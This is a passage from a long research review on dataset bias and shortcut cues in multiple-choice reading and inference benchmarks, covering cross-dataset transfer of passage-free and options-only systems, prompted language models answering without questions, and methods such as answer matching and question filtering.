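Liusie and colleagues argue in the opposite direction, taking successful transfer as evidence of something other than bias. But while a large drop shows that two datasets differ in a way that affects the model's performance, a small drop shows only that they are similar in the ways that affect it, and those similarities may include shared flaws.

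Torralba and Efros listed photographers' tendency to take pictures of objects in similar ways as a likely cause of bias, and noted that this bias "might be similar across the different datasets". In a Google image search for mugs, they found that almost all the handles were on the right. A classifier that relied on the handle being on the right could transfer well from one collection of web photographs to another but miss many of the mugs in a real kitchen. They wrote that measuring a dataset's bias properly would require comparing it with the real visual world, but any sample of that world would be another dataset that might have its own biases.

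A later paper, *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, proposed a way to train one model on several datasets at once. The model learns separate weights for each dataset's bias and one set of weights common to all the datasets. The paper treats the common weights as the best available approximation to a model trained on unbiased data. This method can remove biases that differ between datasets, but a bias they all share, such as a preference for mugs with handles on the right, would end up in the common weights.

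Another way to test for bias is to train a classifier to name the dataset that an image comes from. Torralba and Efros's classifier was right 39% of the time with 12 datasets, compared with 8% for guessing. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with three much larger web collections. Their neural network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

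If a network can tell which dataset an image came from, the datasets differ, but the difference may be irrelevant to the task. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) found that much of the network's success came from the images' original resolution, which leaves traces even after resizing. When they grouped the images by content instead, the groups matched the datasets barely better than chance.

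A classifier could surely also distinguish COSMOS QA from RACE++, even if it relied only on the option "None of the above choices". Its success would not show whether the distractors in the two datasets share a weakness.

### Why transfer misses a shared bias

Suppose the longest option is right 40% of the time in each of two four-option datasets, and a system trained on one learns only to choose the longest option. It scores 40% on both. If a system trained on the other dataset learns the same rule, the retained share is (40 − 25) / (40 − 25), or 100%, so transfer is perfect even though both systems only compare the lengths of the options.

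The same system would score 25% on a third dataset where length is unrelated to correctness, and 15% on a fourth where the longest option is right only 15% of the time. Its rule is equally superficial in every case, and its score changes only because the longest option is correct more often in some datasets than in others.

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) works this out mathematically for a model that can rely on either a stable feature or a shortcut. Let ρ_train be the shortcut's average correlation with the right label in the training data, and ρ_test its correlation in new data. When the data are noisy, there is a threshold γ such that:

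- the model adopts the shortcut if ρ_train > γ;
- having adopted it, the model fails on new data if ρ_test < γ;
- it does worse than guessing if ρ_test < 0.

If both correlations are above γ, the model relies on the shortcut, but a transfer test does not detect this. The options-only system trained on RACE++ scored above chance on ReClor and below chance on COSMOS QA, which suggests that its preferences among answer options helped on the first dataset and hurt on the second.

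### Shared writing habits

Anyone who writes a multiple-choice question must invent wrong answers that look right. Teachers in China and crowd workers in America may do this in similar ways without any contact, such as by exaggerating a true statement or adding an unexpected detail. If these habits explain the transfer, then the transfer should not depend on knowledge of the subject, and it should disappear on questions whose writers avoided them.

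Distractors have the same role here as photographs without cars in the vision experiments. Torralba and Efros found that these negative examples can be biased too. When they tested car detectors on car-free images from all six collections instead of one, performance fell by 16% to 20% for three of the collections. A detector had partly learned to tell cars from the particular kinds of car-free images in one collection. Similarly, a passage-free system may learn to tell right answers from the kinds of wrong answers one group writes, and this will carry over if another group writes the same kinds.

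The options-only results are the best available evidence on writing habits that show in the options themselves. If right answers in RACE++ and COSMOS QA were similar in length or style, a system trained on the RACE++ options should have beaten chance on COSMOS QA. It scored below chance, so similar length or style is a poor explanation for the 54.0%. Huang and colleagues had asked their writers to avoid such cues, which makes the result less surprising.

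However, the two datasets could still share a fairly strong cue of this kind despite the low score. If the system often chose "None of the above" by mistake, it could have done well on the other questions and still scored badly overall. If that option is as common in the development set as in the whole dataset, a system that chose it wherever it appeared would have to answer nearly half of the remaining questions correctly to reach the actual score of 21.4%.

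An options-only system also cannot detect patterns that connect the options to the question, such as a right answer that repeats a word from the question. Such cues exist in real data. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* gave BERT the SNLI hypotheses plus the last noun of each premise, and accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. In one item, adding the word "camera" was enough for the model to correctly label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. The most similar training examples included several captions about children smiling at a camera.

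For ReClor, where the question added almost nothing, shared option form remains a good explanation.

### Shared shortcuts in other language tasks

Results from natural language inference give a rough idea of how much transfer shared habits can produce. The table shows how well the hypothesis-only network from *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* transferred between SNLI and MultiNLI, measured by AUC (0.5 for guessing). The MultiNLI column covers only the evaluation data from the same kinds of text as MultiNLI's training data.

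| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| MultiNLI | 0.65 | 0.73 |

For these figures, the retained share is 58% from SNLI to MultiNLI and 42% in the other direction, compared with 67% and 42% for the passage-free systems between RACE++ and COSMOS QA. The comparison is loose because AUC and accuracy are different scales, but retained shares of this size clearly do not require a skill. However, crowd workers wrote both inference datasets under similar instructions, so shared writing habits are more likely there than between school exams and questions about blogs.

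#### Question answering

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examines whether testing a model on a different dataset reveals that it relies on shortcuts. The study compares ten models trained on SQuAD for extractive question answering, in which a model marks the answer in a passage. It considers five known shortcuts, such as choosing text close to words from the question, or choosing the first name in the passage when the question asks "who".

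One study measured how much models rely on each of several shortcuts by dividing SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut answers and those it does not. A model's reliance on a shortcut is the percentage by which its accuracy falls from the first group to the second. The study ranked the models twice, by average reliance and by accuracy on five other datasets. If tests on other datasets expose shortcuts, the two rankings should agree.

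Only some of the rankings agreed. Štefánik and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset in turn and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts.

| Dataset | τ when used to rank models | Shortcut reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.8% |
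| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Models trained on any of these datasets relied on shortcuts that researchers had identified in SQuAD models. Those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as the SQuAD model did. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the datasets largely share their shortcuts, so relying on them could even raise a model's score on a new dataset. Someone who chose the model with the best score on NewsQA or Natural Questions could pick one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the least reliant model did.

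With only ten models, two unrelated rankings often have a τ of 0.25 by chance, and the difference between 0.70 and 0.87 depends on the order of a few pairs of models. The low values for SearchQA and Natural Questions are therefore more informative than the order of the other four datasets.

Those low values may have a cause other than shared shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues suspect the unusual format of the passages in the two datasets. Models can also learn strong shortcuts from a dataset that is good at exposing them, as they do with TriviaQA. Their experiment establishes that datasets from different sources can share shortcuts, so a good score on another dataset doesn't rule them out. It does not show how often a model with such a score relies on a shared shortcut.

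#### Newly written inference items

If shared habits come from how researchers ask for the data, new writers given the same instructions should produce the same cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026). They built 368 new inference items, mostly from sentences in Wikipedia pages newer than 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote the hypotheses in two styles. For one style, the models received MultiNLI's original instructions and examples from that dataset. For the other, they received instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

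Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only the items on which all labels agreed. This left 168 items in MultiNLI's style and 148 without its cues. The other 52 items are pairs of sentences from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles.

The researchers then applied a simple classifier that was trained on the words and word pairs in MultiNLI's hypotheses and was never given a premise. Guessing among three labels scores about 33%.

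| Items | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 54.3% |
| New, in MultiNLI's style | 65.5% |
| New, without its cues | 41.9% |

None of MultiNLI's writers took part, yet the classifier did better on the imitations than on MultiNLI. Negation words appeared in 39% of the contradictions written in MultiNLI's style and in none of the cue-free ones. The classifier's scores on the two new sets differed by almost 24 points, which is more than four standard errors. The cues thus varied with the writing instructions, although the examples in the prompts may have contributed as much as the instructions did. The classifier's small margin on the cue-free items suggests that the new instructions did not remove every cue.

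Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested eight large language models after deleting all the nouns from the items. The models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on items in MultiNLI's style, compared with 37% to 57% on the cue-free items. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words such as "not", the seven models tested kept less of their above-chance accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the cue-free items (62% to 74%).

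With the complete text, all eight models scored at least 93% on the cue-free items. They could evidently draw the inferences without cues, and the cues mattered when other information was missing. A passage-free system always lacks information, so its score may reflect cues that a full-input system would hardly need. The exact percentages are uncertain because the new items are few, most have a label from only one volunteer, and the cue-free hypotheses are also longer.

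Neither Štefánik and colleagues nor Talman and Chatzikyriakidis studied multiple-choice reading. Their results make shared bias a serious possibility for RACE++ and COSMOS QA but don't show that it exists there. The two datasets' question writers worked under very different instructions, which makes shared bias less likely. But both groups had to supply one right answer and several tempting wrong ones, and that may be enough to produce some of the same habits.

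### Knowledge from pretraining

ELECTRA may have learned from its pretraining text that a parent without a daycare centre looks for a babysitter. If so, training on RACE++ only taught the system to give a high score to an option that fits the question. The knowledge that helped on COSMOS QA would not have come from RACE++, so "transfer" would be a slightly misleading name for the effect. The system could still be using a skill, but it would have learned that skill in pretraining.

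Pretrained knowledge can produce high scores without the evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five language models on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, after removing the texts that contain the answers. The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. A classifier that used only the words of the questions scored 64.5% on recent test sets, slightly less than the 64.9% from always giving the most common answer. Simple wording cues therefore cannot explain the models' success, and biomedical knowledge probably does. The models were much larger than ELECTRA, so the result shows only that pretrained knowledge is a possible explanation.

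On COSMOS QA, the passage-free system scored 54.0% after training on RACE++ and 33.1% after training on ReClor, although both versions started from the same ELECTRA encoder. If training merely activated knowledge that ELECTRA already had, the choice of training data should have made little difference. But ReClor's questions are few and repetitive, and may have failed to bring out what ELECTRA knew. Pretraining could therefore still supply the knowledge, while the training questions determine whether the system learns to use it.

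If this version is right, better-pretrained encoders should transfer more. Liusie and colleagues used only ELECTRA, though they expected similar results from other encoders. Pang and colleagues tested five models on QuALITY without the articles, and after training on RACE alone, their scores differed by less than three points. But all five had extensive pretraining, and general knowledge may not help much with questions about the plot of an unfamiliar story.

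### Overlapping items and sources

A system could also succeed on a second dataset because it had seen some of the same questions in the first. This is very unlikely for RACE++ and COSMOS QA, because crowd workers wrote the COSMOS QA questions specially for that dataset.

A common source is a more realistic concern for DREAM, because its questions, like those in RACE++, come from English exams for Chinese learners. If a common source were the main reason for transfer, a system trained on RACE++ should do especially well on DREAM. But in the experiment by Raina and colleagues, the system did better on COSMOS QA. It scored 46.1% on DREAM, which has three options, and 52.8% on COSMOS QA, which has four. That is 19% of the way from chance to a perfect score on DREAM, and 37% on COSMOS QA.

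DREAM may just contain fewer cues, so this comparison does not measure how much the common source helped, but it does show that a large effect does not require one. The Cambridge exams in *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* also support this, because a passage-free system trained on RACE++ covered about a third of the distance there. But Cambridge's questions come from professional writers of English exams, who may follow some of the same conventions as teachers in China.

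### Is world knowledge a bias?

Whether transfer rules out dataset bias also depends on what counts as bias. One view is that real-world knowledge doesn't count. A babysitter is a sensible substitute for a daycare centre outside COSMOS QA too, so a system that chooses this answer has learned something true. Huang and colleagues built the dataset to test such judgements, and found that 93.8% of a sample of 500 questions required common sense as well as the passage. Liusie and colleagues leave it to test designers to decide what kind of world knowledge is acceptable in a particular set of questions.

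The opposing view is that bias depends on the purpose of the test. Torralba and Efros wrote that it makes little sense to call a dataset unbiased without specifying the observer and the task. If the task is to measure reading, a question that candidates can answer without reading distorts the result, even if what they know is true. The question about the uses of Google would be acceptable in a technology quiz, but it is a poor test of whether someone understood a passage.

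Even in simple cases, it is hard to tell an artifact from a real regularity. Children tend to smile for photographs, so a link between "camera" and a child who is not crying may reflect the world. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* treats this link as an artifact because a single noun seems useless to a human reader. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* leaves open whether such patterns are a fault in the data or "some kind of nature".

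A system that answers without the passage must be able to judge which option is most plausible, and plausible options must tend to be right. Separating these two requirements resolves part of the disagreement. Judging plausibility takes real knowledge about the world, but whether plausible options tend to be right depends on the test. A test writer can choose a passage in which something unexpected happens, such as a mother in a blog taking her baby to work.

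The sensible answer to a question about babysitters need not be the right one in a reading test. If test writers in both China and America usually make it the right one, their datasets share a bias, because the same regularity links options to correctness in each. The system may therefore be using a real skill and exploiting a shared bias at the same time, so evidence that it has the skill doesn't count against the bias.

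Whether the difference between judging plausibility and counting words matters depends on how people will use the score. It is crucial for someone studying what ELECTRA knows. But for an examiner who wants candidates to read the passage, both are ways to answer without reading it, and judging plausibility may be worse because candidates can also use their knowledge to do it.

### Missing controls

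The simplest further experiment that could separate the explanations is to pair each set of options with the question from another item and retest the passage-free system without retraining it. Accuracy should fall sharply if the system relies on how the options fit the question, but hardly change if it relies on the wording of the options. Liusie and colleagues instead compared two separately trained systems, which may have learned different rules. Swapping the questions would also keep the input closer to the system's training data than deleting them would.

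A sharp fall in accuracy would not show whether the model had used knowledge or a habit of the question writers, such as repeating the question's words in the right answer. The experimenters could test this by rewording each question so that it shared no important words with any option. The model could then still use knowledge, but it could no longer match repeated words.

New questions could more directly separate the effect of writers' habits from that of real-world knowledge. One group of writers could follow instructions that rule out known cues, as in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment, but write complete reading questions with four options. Another group could write as usual from passages about invented animals, places and customs, where real-world knowledge would help little. About 500 questions of each kind would give a standard error of roughly two points, small enough to distinguish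 a score near 54% from one near 25%.

Another control is to train a network with ELECTRA's structure but no pretraining, so that it would have to learn everything from the exam questions. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the transfer from RACE++ to COSMOS QA or to the new questions.

| Change | Habits in the options | Habits linking question and options | Pretrained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
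| Mismatched questions | Little change | Large fall | Large fall |
| Reworded questions | Little change | Large fall | Little change |
| New questions without known cues | Large fall | Large fall | Little change |
| New questions about invented facts | Little change | Little change | Large fall |
| No pretraining | Little change | Little change | Large fall |

The predictions are simplified, since several causes may operate at once. Pretraining also teaches a model vocabulary and grammar as well as facts, so a network without it might fail to recognise even a simple writing habit when the words change. If that network did well on RACE++ but failed on COSMOS QA, that would be good evidence that the transfer depends on pretraining. If it did badly on both, the experiment would show little about why transfer occurs.

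Liusie and colleagues have published their code, and COSMOS QA's development questions are available with their answers. The test with mismatched questions would therefore only require pairing existing questions with different existing options.

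## Do current language models use such shortcuts on tests they were not trained for?

A general language model can take a multiple-choice test by following a written instruction, called a prompt, without training on that test. Models from 2024 and 2025 scored well above chance this way even when they saw only the answer options. Most of these tests measure knowledge and have no passage, so the results are only indirect evidence about reading tests such as RACE++ and COSMOS QA.

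### Prompting as a transfer test

Liusie and colleagues had to train ELECTRA on one dataset before they could test it on another, but a general language model can be tested without that step. If the model's training data did not include the test dataset, a score above chance must come from knowledge or from habits that many test writers share.

This question is hard to answer because the model's training text may well have included questions from the dataset. If it included the test questions with their answers, the model may only have to recall them. If it included only other questions from the same source, the model could still have learned the writers' habits, much as if the researcher had fine-tuned it on those questions. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on the internet. Developers rarely disclose all their training data,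 so outsiders can seldom rule out either kind of exposure.

Unlike ELECTRA, a prompted model also sees all the options together, so it can look for an odd one out.

### The first options-only prompts

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues gave four openly available models the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag without the questions. HellaSwag asks which ending best continues an everyday scene. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model clearly did better than always choosing the most common answer letter would have. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA 2 on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed many of the answers.

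Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples from the dataset, so this was not a pure transfer test. Although so few examples can't teach a model much, they could show it what the right endings in HellaSwag tend to sound like.

To check for memorisation, the researchers gave the models the question with four copies of the right answer, four blank options, or no options at all. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the strategy of always choosing the most common letter only once, and then barely. This result rules out only memory of the letters. A model that remembered the words of the right answer but not its letter would also fail this check, and it could still recognise those words among four different options.

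The researchers also asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options, so they were probably comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models with usable results did better when judging options separately, perhaps because they struggled with several long endings in one prompt.

Finally, the models had to guess the missing question from the options and then answer their own guess. They scored about as well as when they chose an answer from the options directly. In a sample of LLaMA 2's correct answers on ARC, 43 of the guessed questions could be answered from the options, and 42% of those had the same meaning as the original question.

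### Reasoning models

Newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested whether this makes them better at answering without seeing the question. The study used 12 models from six families, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and 1,000 random questions from each of three tests, ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA (which covers graduate-level knowledge in 285 subjects).

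The prompts contained no solved examples, which makes this a cleaner transfer test than the one in 2024. The prompts also included an instruction to use "any strategy necessary" to find the right answer. Each model took the tests with and without the questions, once answering directly and once after reasoning.

All 12 models scored well above chance (25%) when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The table gives the options-only accuracy of six of the models, in percent.

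| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

Reasoning raised these scores by two or three points on average. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance. GPT-5 Mini's gains of more than six points are the exception. Across all 12 models and three datasets, reasoning significantly improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 cases, compared with at least 25 of 36 when the models also saw the question.

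Balepur and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. It wrote much more at the higher settings, but its options-only accuracy rose only slightly. The pattern was the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. If the models had been working out subtle cues step by step, longer reasoning should have helped more, so they seem to get most of what they can from the options with little reasoning.

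On SuperGPQA, three of the models that answered directly did only a little better when shown the question than when shown only the answer options. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these models may have relied on cues in the options even when they could see the question. The questions may instead have been too hard for the models to make much use of them. Seeing the question helped more when models reasoned before answering, which fits either explanation.

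The newest models in this experiment date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. A preprint search found no options-only scores for the stronger models.

### What the written reasoning shows

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues first checked whether the two were connected. GPT-5 identified the model's chosen option from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. They also altered the options of 42 ARC questions, for instance by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana". The models always either mentioned the change or switched answers. These checks make the reasoning useful evidence, but they don't prove that it caused the answers.

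The researchers then read 180 pieces of reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 wrote when given only the answer options to ARC questions, and sorted the strategies. These included recalling facts about the options, ruling out false statements, looking for patterns and trying to guess the question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees.

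Some of the reasoning was much more superficial. One model preferred 1.5 because it looked "messier" than the other numbers. On ARC, reasoning that relied on such cues led to wrong answers more often than other reasoning did, but on MMLU the researchers found no clear difference.

Guessing the question often worked. When a model tried this on ARC and chose the right option, its guess matched the original question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. None of the guesses repeated the original wording, but a model could still have rephrased a question it remembered from training.

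Balepur and colleagues argue that success without the question is not always a flaw, because a model that works out a science question from the answer options and answers it is using knowledge of science, which the test is meant to measure. This defence is weaker for a reading test. Even if the model guessed the question perfectly, it would not have seen the passage, so a correct answer would not show that it could understand the passage.

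The defence also doesn't cover every case in the study. In one ARC question, the options for what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was now the right answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

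### Training on the options

A prompted model can miss cues in the answer options that it would learn to use if trained on them. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to choose the right answer from the options alone. They used a dataset's own training questions where these existed. Otherwise, they trained the model on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half.

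The last column of the table adjusts for the different numbers of options.

| Test | Chance | Options-only accuracy after fine-tuning | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
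| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images, and the model received neither the image nor the question. DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with roughly 500 million parameters, did about as well as Qwen on TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and MMLU, but it learned nothing from the two ten-option language tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. As with BERT on COSMOS QA, the weaker model failed to learn cues that a stronger one learned.

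GoldenSwag is a selection of HellaSwag questions intended to remove such problems. Models prompted with its answer options, without fine-tuning, do worse on it than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model did better. The selection evidently made the cues harder to use without training but left plenty that a model can learn.

Chandak and colleagues give two examples of cues in MMLU-Pro. In a biology question, the right option lists six parts of a cell and is much longer than the others. In a chemistry question, the right answer is "0", the only option without a unit. The length cue might well help on another test, since preferring the longest option also works slightly better than guessing on RACE. The missing unit is a rare slip that may not recur even within MMLU-Pro.

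MMLU-Pro also has a more systematic weakness, because it expanded MMLU's four options to ten with wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. If a model could recognise all six additions, and then did as well on the four original options as the fine-tuned model did on MMLU, it would score 39%, almost the same as Qwen's 41%. The calculation is rough because the two tests don't contain exactly the same questions, but it shows that recognising machine-written text could account for most of the result.

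Chandak and colleagues propose leaving out the options. In their method, answer matching, the model writes its own answer and a second model decides whether it means the same as a reference answer. On questions from MATH, a mathematics test, they compared both answer matching and multiple-choice scores with a reliable automatic check. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Answer matching reached 0.97 even with a small model as the judge, while multiple-choice scores reached 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option for questions it could not answer without the options.

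Answer matching needs questions that make sense without the options and have only one right answer. Human annotators accepted 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, and the models' scores on these fell by more than 20% when they had to write their own answers. On a reading test, answer matching would remove the cues in the options, but a candidate could still answer the question about Make-A-Wish with "sick children" without reading the passage.

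### Is the gap between prompting and training the dataset-specific part?

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with the answer options alone, 13 points above chance. Training on options from the same test raised its score to 41%. The prompted model therefore had 42% of the trained model's margin above chance. This figure resembles a retained share, but the two scores may not separate general ability from patterns specific to MMLU-Pro.

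The 18 points probably include some general ability as well. A prompted model may fail to use a cue it could use, because the prompt doesn't make clear that guessing is expected. When Balepur and colleagues switched to a standard prompt that did not encourage any strategy, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's options-only score on ARC, with reasoning, fell from 48.4% to 41.3%. They found that such drops came mainly from models declining to answer. Part of Qwen's improvement may therefore just come from guessing more often.

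Fine-tuning can also teach shared biases. If a model learns from MMLU-Pro to prefer long options, that preference may help on other tests, but the improvement would still count towards the 18 points. Conversely, the 13 points may include some dataset-specific patterns if Qwen's original training data included MMLU-Pro or its sources.

The score of a small model trained on the answer options is not an upper limit on what a stronger model can score without that training. The fine-tuned Qwen scored 39% on MMLU, while GPT-5 Mini scored 49.2% on a sample of MMLU questions, although the researchers did not fine-tune it on that test. The formula for the retained share would give 173%. GPT-5 Mini probably knows much more than Qwen, and knowledge helps it rule out false options or guess what the question was. It may also remember more of the test.

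The same comparison may therefore mean different things on different tests. On MMLU, which uses exam questions written by people, a model's general knowledge seems to matter more than practice. On GoldenSwag, practice raised the score to 93%, even though the way its questions were selected had made prompting less successful. Patterns specific to the dataset are a more likely explanation for that result.

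A third system, Qwen fine-tuned on the options of a different test and then scored on MMLU-Pro, would separate the two better. It would have learned to guess from options without being exposed to MMLU-Pro's quirks. Its improvement over the prompted model would measure general guessing skill and bias shared by the two tests, and the remaining gap to 41% would be a better estimate of the dataset-specific part. Liusie and colleagues ran essentially this experiment with ELECTRA.

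### A cue that could cross datasets

If prompted models use shared biases, some cues should mark right answers in tests written by unconnected people. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) examined one possible cue, how much people write about each option. For example, far more texts discuss Paris than Tallinn or Antananarivo. A language model learns from such texts, so if these three were the options, it might favour Paris without knowing the question.

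To measure this, the researchers combined a question's options into one search and retrieved the five most relevant passages from Wikipedia. They assigned each passage to the option closest to it in meaning and counted the option with the most passages as the most prevalent. They applied the method to exam questions from two courses at their own university and to SciQ, a set of science questions written by crowd workers. The table shows how often the right answer was the most prevalent option.

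| Questions | Number | Chance | Right answer most prevalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology, three options | 319 | 33.3% | 34.2% |
| Biopsychology, four options | 278 | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| Immunopharmacology | 489 | 25.0% | 27.4% |
| SciQ | 939 | 25.0% | 34.0% |

The SciQ result is about six standard errors above chance and the four-option biopsychology result is a little over two, but the other two results could easily be luck. Zotos and colleagues also compared the average share of passages assigned to the right answer, a more sensitive measure, and found a reliable difference for every set except the three-option one. The university exams are private, so a model that used this cue on them could not be relying on memory of the questions.

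The prevalence cue depends on the texts and on who writes the distractors. It did not appear consistently in BEIR, a larger and more varied collection that includes news and forum posts. When the researchers had language models write new distractors for SciQ, the right answer was the most prevalent option in 39% of questions with distractors from the largest Qwen model, but in only 19% with distractors from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A model that had learned to favour prevalent options would gain on the Qwen version and lose on the GPT-OSS version. Like option length, prevalence can therefore be a bias that only some groups of writers share.

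People don't seem to notice when the right answer is more prevalent. In one study, 106 people saw the options without the questions and chose the term they thought the public would recognise most widely. For most of the question sets, they judged right answers no more recognisable than wrong ones, and often judged prevalent options less recognisable. The university questions were also no easier for students when the right answer was more prevalent.

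Zotos and colleagues did not test whether language models choose the more prevalent option, so it is not known whether models use this cue. Even if they do, it is too weak to explain the margins of 14 to 28 points in the table of prompted models. It would probably help even less on RACE++ or COSMOS QA, where many options describe what somebody did or felt rather than naming a concept that an encyclopedia would cover.

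### Prompted models on reading tests

A preprint search found no scores for models from 2025 or 2026 answering RACE or ReClor questions without the passages, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such scores for COSMOS QA. The closest evidence is from 2024, when *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* tested GPT-4 on German questions about simplified news articles for language learners. The researchers had not trained GPT-4 on this task, but without the articles it guessed the answers better than six students and recent graduates did.

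The questions that people could guess were mostly about well-known events or general facts. Questions about the text itself, such as what the article says about a subject, were harder to guess because several answers were plausible. Prior knowledge therefore explains much of the guessing, as one would expect with news. GPT-4's guesses agreed only weakly with the human readers' guesses, but the readers agreed just as weakly with one another.

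More recent results come from tests with long documents. In *LongBench v2* (2024), most models scored between 25% and 30% without the documents, about what they would get by guessing. They did best on the kinds of task where they had probably seen the documents in training. In *MGAL* (2026), the average accuracy of 12 models on one task fell from 73% with the document to 31% without it. Questions about common sense or general policy were still partly answerable, but questions about details were not. In one case, the models answered that there were "many" obstacles when the document named two.

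*OKBench* (2025) uses another way to keep memory out of the results, creating multiple-choice questions from new articles. People answered only 10% correctly before reading the articles. That is worse than random guessing among nine options, so the participants may have declined to guess, and the figure is weak evidence about cues in the options.

Tests without answer options show how much the multiple-choice format contributes to scores when models don't see the passage. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), four small OLMo models answered only 2% to 6% of SQuAD questions correctly without the passage. But larger models can know more of the answers. In *LastingBench* (2025), the best scores without the passages reached 41% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The researchers took this as a sign of memorisation,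 though a model could also know the facts from other texts. The questions had no answer options, so the models could not have used wrong options as clues.

The near-chance scores on *LongBench v2* are the best evidence that a prompted model can fail to find shortcuts in a reading test. But those models were not first trained on the options, so the options may still contain cues. On MMLU-Pro, such training more than doubled Qwen's margin over chance.

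## Can tests be written or filtered so that shortcuts stop working?

A test designer can train a system on a test's own questions, without the passages, and delete the questions it answers correctly. This removes questions with cues peculiar to that test, but a later model may have learned other ways of guessing from other data. The passage-free system trained on RACE++ scored 54.0% on COSMOS QA without any training on COSMOS QA. A filter built from a system trained on another dataset might therefore flag different questions from one trained on the test itself.

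This is an inference, because Liusie and colleagues did not compare their systems question by question, and the overall accuracies are not enough to confirm it. The system trained on COSMOS QA answered 68.5% of the questions correctly. If a designer deleted those questions, the system trained on RACE++ could get all of the remaining ones right, or none. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, it would still score 54% on the remaining questions. Testing this would require running both systems on the same questions, deleting the ones that one system gets right, and scoring the other on the rest.

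Small exams have too few questions to train a good classifier. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* covers only 448 questions, so it uses a classifier trained on RACE++, which may miss cues found only in Cambridge exams. Liusie and colleagues, who proposed screening questions by their effective number of options, also warn that a question that passes the screen is not necessarily a good one.

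### Writing wrong answers to a plan

Berzak and colleagues tried to prevent guessing when they wrote OneStopQA. Each question has four options with fixed roles, and the writers marked the critical span, the part of the paragraph that the right answer depends on. For example, one question asks about the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs. The paragraph explains that the convention governs international drugs policy, and that Bolivia got an exemption so its indigenous people could chew coca leaves.

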